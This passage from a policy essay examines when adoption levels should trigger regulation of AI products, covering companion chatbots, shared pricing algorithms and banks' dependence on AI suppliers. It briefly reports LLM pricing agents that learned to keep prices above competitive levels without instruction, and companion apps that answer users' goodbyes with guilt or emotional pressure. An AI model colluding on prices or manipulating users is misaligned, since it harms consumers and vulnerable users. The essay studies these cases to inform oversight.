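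In 2020 the association added tokens that each tracked a single currency and abandoned its plan to let anyone help run the network. It renamed itself Diem that December, and in 2021 it dropped its application for a Swiss licence and arranged for an American bank, Silvergate, to issue a dollar token. In January 2022 it sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million. Its chief executive, Stuart Levey, said that talks with federal regulators had made it clear the project could not go ahead.

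Supporters of the authorities can point to the redesign, which addressed several of the original objections. They also argue that a currency controlled by a company as large as Facebook could have weakened central banks and been nearly impossible to withdraw. A US government working group warned in 2021 that combining a currency issuer with a large commercial company could concentrate too much economic power. The EU used the time to write MiCA, its regulation on crypto-assets.

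Critics think the authorities killed a safe product. David Marcus, who had led the project at Facebook, wrote in 2024 that the decision was political, that the team had answered every regulatory concern by 2021, and that Powell had been open to a limited launch. He has an obvious interest in this version. But tokens of this kind, called stablecoins, grew anyway, from about $5 billion in 2019 to more than $250 billion by mid-2025. The largest, Tether, had started years earlier without waiting for this kind of approval.

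The authorities may still have been right, because that growth took years and happened mostly among crypto traders. Governments had time to learn from it, including from the 2022 collapse of the TerraUSD stablecoin, which wiped out tens of billions of dollars. Facebook could have reached ordinary shoppers much faster. When the United States passed a stablecoin law in 2025, it still barred listed companies outside finance from issuing stablecoins unless a committee of senior officials agreed unanimously.

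It was reasonable for regulators to demand answers before Diem launched, because its growth could have been sudden and hard to reverse. But the American authorities never published criteria that Diem could meet, or a formal refusal that it could challenge in court. They also never allowed a limited launch that they could learn from. A launch capped at, say, 100,000 people for a year would have shown how people used the currency, at little risk to any central bank.

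### Whether caps protect incumbents

A cap on permits can make existing ones valuable and give their owners a reason to defend the cap. New York City limited the number of taxi licences in 1937, and by 2014 a licence could sell for more than $1 million. In 2018, when Uber and Lyft already had most of the ride-hailing business, the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Juno, a smaller competitor, closed the next year. Its owner partly blamed the city's new rules, though these included minimum pay for drivers as well as the cap.

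Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) argues that being the first and only company with a commercial exemption gives Zoox the advantages of incumbency, particularly if NHTSA develops its oversight around Zoox's technology. (Nuro, a delivery company, received an exemption in 2020 for small vehicles that carried only goods.) But anyone can apply for an exemption, and the 2,500-vehicle limit applies to Zoox as well. That limit favours companies like Waymo more, since they can expand without an exemption.

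Older EU chemicals law shows how rules can protect incumbents without any cap. Before REACH, companies had to test a new chemical once they sold more than 10 kilograms a year, but they had no comparable duty for the about 100,000 chemicals already on the market in 1981. This gave them a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals. REACH put old and new chemicals into the same tonnage bands. An AI rule should likewise apply to products already on sale.

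An authority can design a cap that leaves room for newcomers, but each design has a drawback. If each company may serve 1 million people, a newcomer has the same allowance as the leader, but 20 companies could together serve 20 million. Adoption may then be too widespread to reverse, especially if the companies all use the same model. A shared cap of 5 million prevents this, but the first companies to enter the market will use it up unless the authority reserves part of it for newcomers or auctions it for short periods.

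### Review and exit

Temporary rules often last longer than planned. New York's 2018 limit on ride-hailing licences was meant to be a twelve-month pause, but the city kept it for years. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, before Concorde had carried a paying passenger. The ban limited speed instead of noise, so it applied even to quieter aircraft, and no president ordered its repeal until 2025.

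Numbers written into statute are particularly hard to change. In 2017 the House voted to raise the vehicle exemption cap to 25,000 and then in steps to 100,000, but the bill never became law (Automotive Fleet). Another bill would raise the cap to 90,000 (Electrek, 2026), but by June 2026 the responsible House committee had not reached bipartisan agreement on that bill (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). In July the Transportation Department asked Congress to "lift restrictive deployment caps" (Fischer, 2026, *Green Lights and Red Flags*).

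NHTSA has more freedom over how exempted vehicles operate. Its 2026 guidance lets it attach an operating authorisation to an exemption and later change the permitted places and conditions without restarting the process. This is a better model for AI. Legislators should set a cap's purpose, its outer limits and the evidence that justifies changing it, and let the authority adjust the cap within those limits after publishing its reasons. Companies will lobby the authority too, but it can correct a mistake in months.

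If a restriction expires unless the authority renews it, the authority has to justify it again at each renewal. Between renewals, a company that wants a higher cap should have to provide evidence for it. If a harm takes two years to appear, a one-year cap is useless unless the authority can renew it on the same grounds.

Reporting duties can last longer because they burden companies less. The House's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Bill Sponsor, 2026), as introduced, would have made companies report their self-driving mileage every quarter, but normally for only five years. The duty to report crashes had no such limit. The mileage duty should last longer, because without mileage data nobody can tell whether an increase in crashes means that the cars have become more dangerous or are just driving more.

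Falling use shouldn't be the only reason to end a duty, because a risk can also prove small while the product keeps growing. The authority should state in advance which result would end each duty, for example two years of complete reports and an independent study that finds no more harm among users than among similar people who don't use the product. When use does fall, duties should end at a lower level of adoption than the one at which they began. If they began at 3 per cent and ended as soon as adoption fell to 2.9, a product that hovered around 3 per cent could gain and lose them every quarter.

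## Apply the method to three AI risks

Harm builds up person by person with companion chatbots, within a local market with shared pricing algorithms, and across a whole financial system with banks' AI suppliers, so no single adoption figure can work as a trigger for all three. Nobody has measured a point of no return for any of them, so a regulator has to check whether its decision would change across a plausible range of values for that point.

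### Companion chatbots

Whether companion chatbots are still at low adoption depends on what counts as use. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. Of these, 72 per cent had tried an AI companion, 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month and 13 per cent used one every day. That autumn the Pew Research Center asked a narrower question, and 12 per cent of American teenagers said they had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In an AP-NORC poll in July 2025, 16 per cent of adults said they had used AI for companionship, as did 25 per cent of those under 30.

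**Kind of harm.** A companion chatbot can hurt people in two ways that call for different triggers. It may respond badly to someone considering suicide, and several families have sued chatbot makers after a teenager's death. These failures rise in proportion to use, but a death is irreversible even if the product has few users. A chatbot may also make people emotionally dependent on it. Dependence could outlast the product, but the evidence for it is mixed.

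In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. At the end, the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialised less. The assigned conditions made much less difference. Because people decided how long to talk, loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

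Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking with a companion chatbot or playing word games, and found no significant difference between the groups' social lives. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues reported that people felt less lonely after each day's conversation over a week. In larger trials with 3,532 people in total, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship with its user. A month of conversations had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, though the relationship-seeking models did make people more attached.

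Given these trials, a few minutes of chatbot use a day probably doesn't seriously harm a typical adult within a month. The trials can't show what happens to a lonely 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night for two years, which is the case that worries most legislators.

Two product withdrawals suggest that most users can stop using a chatbot. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it to paying customers within days. When OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, less than a month after announcing the change. Regulators would have learned more about dependence from a study that followed those teenagers for a year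 than from another short experiment.

Regulators should track the share of teenagers who use an AI companion daily and for long periods. Companies can produce similar figures. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or over 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. But OpenAI chose its own definition of attachment, and a regulator would need the same figure by age and from every large provider.

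**Point of no return and lead time.** Suppose a country has 1 million teenagers, and its mental health services could treat 10,000 more of them than they do now. The point of no return is the level of daily use at which more teenagers would need help than the services could treat. That level depends on what share of daily users become dependent enough to need help, which nobody knows.

Lead times are easier to find. California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took about eleven months from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force. China needed only six and a half months from the publication of its draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025 to their entry into force on 15 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Interim Measures*. If the odds of daily use double every year, working back from the point of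 no return gives these triggers:

| Daily users who come to need help | Point of no return (daily use) | Trigger with California's lead time | Trigger with China's lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100%, so never reached | None | None |
| 5% | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| 20% | 5% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

With daily use at 13 per cent, the level in the American survey, a regulator might have no deadline, be close to the trigger, or have passed the point of no return long ago. A restriction on all teenagers would be hard to justify with that much uncertainty. But a study to measure the missing number, the share of daily users who become dependent, would not cost much. If researchers followed 2,000 daily users for a year and 5 per cent became dependent, they would know the true rate to within about one percentage point.

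Crisis procedures should apply from the first user, because a bad answer to a suicidal person is unacceptable at any level of adoption. Registration costs little enough to require at launch too. Current teenage use also gives regulators reason to demand usage data by age, pay for the follow-up study and require makers to let users leave easily. In another study, De Freitas and colleagues found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. Time limits or a ban for minors should wait for the follow-up study, unless early results are alarming.

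**What authorities did.** Most American rules disregard the number of users:

| Authority | Action | What brings a product or company under it |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Crisis procedures, and a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human (since November 2025) | Being an AI companion, however few people use it |
| California, SB 243 | Crisis procedures, disclosure, and break reminders every three hours for known minors (since January 2026) | Being a companion chatbot, however few people use it |
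| US Federal Trade Commission | Orders for information about safety, children and revenue (September 2025) | Being one of seven companies the agency chose, including Character.AI's maker, Meta and OpenAI |
| China | Safety assessments reported to provincial authorities (since July 2026) | Launch, and again at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

China's draft required an assessment when a service launched, when new technology caused major changes, when the service reached one of two user thresholds, and when it might affect national security (Mayer Brown, 2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins also lists the two thresholds and an assessment before launch among the new obligations. The thresholds therefore prompt a second assessment once a service has real users, which is a sensible use of them. A hundred thousand people are roughly 0.01 per cent of China's internet users, so the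 second assessment comes very early.

China's threshold counts heavy and casual users equally. An app with 90,000 users, most of them dependent on it, would avoid the second assessment unless registrations or another event triggered it. The draft dealt with heavy use separately, by requiring providers to prompt people to take a break after two hours and, as Mayer Brown notes, to end a session promptly when the user asked to leave.

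American states have since moved from crisis duties towards restriction. By September 2026 twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, three already in effect and nine due in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). That month California enacted SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The same package of bills limits chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). A session limit fits the harm better than a cap on adoption would, because it restricts how much each child uses a chatbot rather than how many children use one.

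New York followed in October, banning twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires providers to check users' ages by several methods (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) argues that age verification and blanket bans are ineffective ideas borrowed from social media rules. She prefers transparency, better parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. The trials found no large average harm, which supports her case against blanket bans. But they don't justify leaving the matter to parents, who can't see what share of other children become dependent.

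Ambrose also warns of a patchwork of state laws. Legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Because rules start at different times in different states, researchers could compare teenagers across states, but only if someone collects the same usage figures in each one. The triggers in the table count companies, launches or monthly users, but not heavy users.

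### Shared pricing algorithms

**Kind of harm.** German petrol stations provide some of the best evidence that a harm can jump once adoption reaches a critical share. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, such as much more frequent adjustments. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became available.

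Stations that buy the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station whose local market is becoming more profitable might be more willing to buy it, and its margins would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from whether its brand's headquarters had adopted the software, a decision that depends less on local conditions at any one station.

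Margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby. The average increase was 9 per cent, according to a 2020 version of the paper listed by Queen's University under Assad. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software but rose by 28 per cent when both did. That increase began only about a year after the second station adopted. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, stations with no competitor should have gained too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, although nobody has direct evidence that the stations or their suppliers broke the law.

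*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses one explanation, which is that a supplier coordinates its customers. Another is that separate programs each learn that undercutting a rival leads to a price war. The two require different remedies, because a ban on sharing an algorithm would not stop programs from learning this separately.

**Measure.** National adoption says very little about this harm. Suppose every station in a country has exactly one competitor. The table shows in how many of these two-station markets both have adopted the software:

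| National adoption | If adopters avoid each other | If adoption is random | If adopters cluster together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 4% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |

At 50 per cent national adoption, margins could be unchanged in every market, or 28 per cent higher in half of them if that figure holds. An authority therefore has to count adoption separately in each local market.

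The same gap appears in the American rental market. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that landlords used it for at least 10 per cent of American rental homes. But in 2022 the news organisation ProPublica found that ten property managers ran 70 per cent of the flats in one Seattle neighbourhood, and that all ten used RealPage's pricing software.

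The Council estimated the damage at about $70 a month for each affected home. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Calder-Wang and Kim, put it at about $25. The paper also found that landlords with the software cut rents faster when demand fell, so some of the software's effect was better pricing.

Shared pricing probably has no point of no return. If landlords stop pooling their data, they can start competing again, and undoing the arrangement costs little more per flat at 70 per cent adoption than at 10 per cent. Tenants lose money every month until then, but courts can award damages. The case for acting early therefore depends on how much tenants keep losing rather than on irreversibility.

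A trigger based on smooth growth in adoption would not work for rent-pricing software, because one large landlord can move thousands of flats onto it with a single contract. Adoption in a neighbourhood may go from 25 to 45 per cent overnight. The official response is much slower. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025, 37 months after ProPublica's article about the software. A rule already in force when a landlord signs the contract avoids that delay.

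With two sellers, an authority should look closely as soon as the second one adopts. The German study gives no such threshold for a neighbourhood with ten landlords, where the critical share might be 30 per cent or 80. That share affects how many places the authority has to examine, but the authority can start without knowing it. A software supplier knows its customers and can report every area where they control more than 30 per cent of competing homes. If the critical share is 80 per cent, most of those reports will be false alarms that each take an hour to check.

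Regulators should restrict pricing software according to what it does. Software that pools competitors' confidential rents makes coordination easier even if it has only two customers. Regulators can ban that feature and still let landlords use software to adjust rents to demand. A ban on all pricing software would also take away the faster rent cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found.

The authorities regulated conduct and set almost no threshold. Under the proposed settlement, RealPage may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends rents, and may train its models on such data only if it is at least twelve months old. The models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, which directly addresses the local harm. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid the federal government no penalty. Landlords and other defendants separately agreed to pay tenants more than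 $141 million.

A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bans rent-setting software that coordinates landlords. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's prices. The law defines such an algorithm as one that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data. Two users is a very low threshold, and the German duopolies suggest it is right for the smallest markets.

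These laws leave a gap when each seller uses its own pricing program. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer gave two simulated competitors separate pricing agents built on large language models. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to collude. If real sellers hand pricing to such agents, regulators may find no common algorithm or agreement to prosecute.

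An authority can still detect the result if it collects prices. Economists could find the effect only because German fuel stations must report every price change to a public database. Few countries have anything comparable for rents, so creating a similar database for them would be a useful first step. It would have to keep recent rents confidential, or it would give landlords the information that the RealPage settlement takes away.

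### Banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers

**Kind of harm.** Banks that depend on one AI supplier can all stop operating at once, and banks whose models make the same mistakes can all misjudge a market at once. Both harms increase abruptly as the shared dependence grows. An outage ends when the supplier recovers, but the losses from a day without payments or a wave of forced sales remain.

**Measure.** The key measure is the share of an essential service, such as payments, that would stop if one supplier failed. Hardly anyone collects this figure. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes their monitoring of AI adoption as still at an early stage in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). The Board received 28 responses to a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one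 international organisation. Most collected data on AI use, usually through voluntary surveys of firms. A few tried to assess which AI services were critical, and there was little evidence that any examined in depth how easily a bank could replace its supplier.

The report proposes better indicators, including the number of systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations and the number of critical services that depend on one supplier or on closely connected ones. It found no direct measures of shared mistakes, so authorities would have to start by counting how many institutions use each popular model. It also cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. Supervisors could ask banks to record what stopped working during each outage.

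Britain has some of the best published figures. According to the Financial Stability Board, outside suppliers provided 33 per cent of AI uses in British finance in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 per cent of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18 per cent. Firms considered only about 16 per cent of the externally supplied uses highly material, or about 5 per cent of all their AI uses (33% × 16%).

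That 5 per cent is weak reassurance because it counts uses of AI, so a tool that approves half the country's card payments counts the same as one that sorts a small insurer's post. Firms also decided for themselves which uses were material. However, the Board found that generative AI was apparently little used for critical functions so far, so the dependence was probably still small in 2024.

**Point of no return and lead time.** Suppose other systems and staff could take over 20 per cent of a country's payments for a day if an AI supplier failed. If the supplier handled more than that, some payments would not be made. A central bank could test its country's spare capacity, but for now a critical share of 10 per cent is as plausible as one of 40 per cent.

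European supervisors took ten months to name their first critical technology suppliers after the relevant law began to apply in January 2025. In Britain, 31 months passed between the regulators' consultation on 7 December 2023 and the first designations taking effect on 13 July 2026, according to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*. The British figure includes the time spent writing the rules, which regulators need to do only once.

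Nobody publishes the growth of reliance on a single supplier for critical services. As a rough stand-in, the odds for the top three model suppliers' share in Britain doubled about every 13 months between 2022 and 2024. At that speed, the trigger would be:

| Critical share of payments | Trigger with a 10-month lead time | Trigger with a 31-month lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 20% | 13% | 5% |
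| 40% | 28% | 11% |

An authority working at Britain's original speed would have to start when one supplier supports between 2 and 11 per cent of payments. It could not rely on a survey published every two years to decide when to start, because the odds would more than triple between surveys.

For every trigger in the table, the first step is to find out which banks depend on which models. Banks should report the models behind their critical services, including those inside software they buy from other companies. The largest banks should also switch off each model for a day, under supervision, to test whether they can operate without it. If a bank can't, the supervisor can require it to keep a second supplier or a manual process ready.

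A cap on any AI supplier's market share would be premature. It could push banks towards worse models without making the system much safer, since models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Having a second supplier helps a bank during an outage, but protecting the market from shared errors requires either limits on what AI may do unsupervised or traders who work differently.

The EU measures a technology supplier's reach in roughly the right way. Under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), supervisors start with the registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts (National Technology News, *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*). A supplier passes the first test of reach if it supports critical or important functions at 10 per cent or more of the firms in a category, such as banks, and those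 firms hold at least 10 per cent of the category's assets. Supervisors also consider how important the firms are to the financial system and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

Ten per cent is within the range of triggers above, so it is a defensible place to start looking. But requiring a supplier to reach a tenth of firms could miss one with a few very large customers.

In November 2025 European regulators designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as critical technology providers to the finance industry, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon, Google Named by EU Among ‘Critical’ Tech Providers for Finance Industry* (2025). Designation lets regulators examine how a supplier manages its risks while its services stay on the market. None of the 19 mainly develops AI models.

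Britain had similar powers from January 2025 but had not designated any suppliers a year later. In October 2025 a cloud outage disrupted many financial firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published in January 2026, the Treasury Committee of MPs accused the authorities of a risky "wait and see" approach. The committee asked for AI-specific stress tests and for major AI and cloud suppliers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

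The Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority rejected that description in April, as Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reported. They replied that existing rules covered AI. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles on model risk and its regular discussions with firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It was also working with foreign authorities to simulate when AI traders might all move the same way.

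The Bank had a point, because it was investigating shared errors, and designation does little to prevent those. But the committee was also right about the delay, because leaving the power to examine suppliers unused for eighteen months meant learning less about them.

The Treasury then acted within the committee's deadline, at least for cloud companies. In July it designated the European or British arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Regulators can now collect information from them, assess their resilience and make rules for their critical services. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the Treasury added those five companies in November, bringing the total to nine.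 The second group came four months after the first, so the lead time for the next supplier should be far shorter than 31 months.

None of the nine is mainly an AI model developer. Leaving these developers out may be correct, since British banks may not yet rely on one for anything essential, and many rent their models through the cloud companies. But oversight covers only each supplier's systemic services, so a model that banks rent through Microsoft or Amazon is covered only if it counts as one. The Treasury could clarify when it would consider designating a model developer by publishing the share of critical services that would have to rely on that developer.

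### The three results

The percentages for chatbots and banks depend on invented capacities and assumed growth rates, so an authority should recalculate them with its own figures before using them.

| | Companion chatbots | Shared pricing algorithms | Banks' AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Crisis failures grow with use; dependence may outlast the product | Jumps when enough local competitors adopt | Jumps when too much of a service relies on one supplier or similar models |
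| What to count | Teenagers who use a companion daily and for long periods | Competing homes or stations in each local market | Share of payments or another essential service, including through subcontractors |
| Point of no return | Unknown; from 5% daily use to never | Probably none; harm begins at two out of two in the smallest markets | Unknown; perhaps 10 to 40% of payments |
| Lead time | 6.5 to 11 months | 37 months for RealPage; none if a rule already exists | 10 to 31 months, and less for later designations |
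| Trigger | First user for crisis duties; for dependence, 2.7 to 15% daily use or none | Second seller in a two-seller market; reports from 30% elsewhere | 2 to 28% of payments |
| Response justified now | Crisis procedures, usage data by age, a long follow-up study, easy exit | Ban on pooling confidential data, reports of local shares, price monitoring | Register of models, switch-off tests, a backup for critical services |
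| What authorities did | US states mostly ignored user numbers; China used them for a second assessment | Restricted conduct, with a threshold of two users in California | Designated 19 suppliers in the EU and nine in Britain, none mainly an AI developer |
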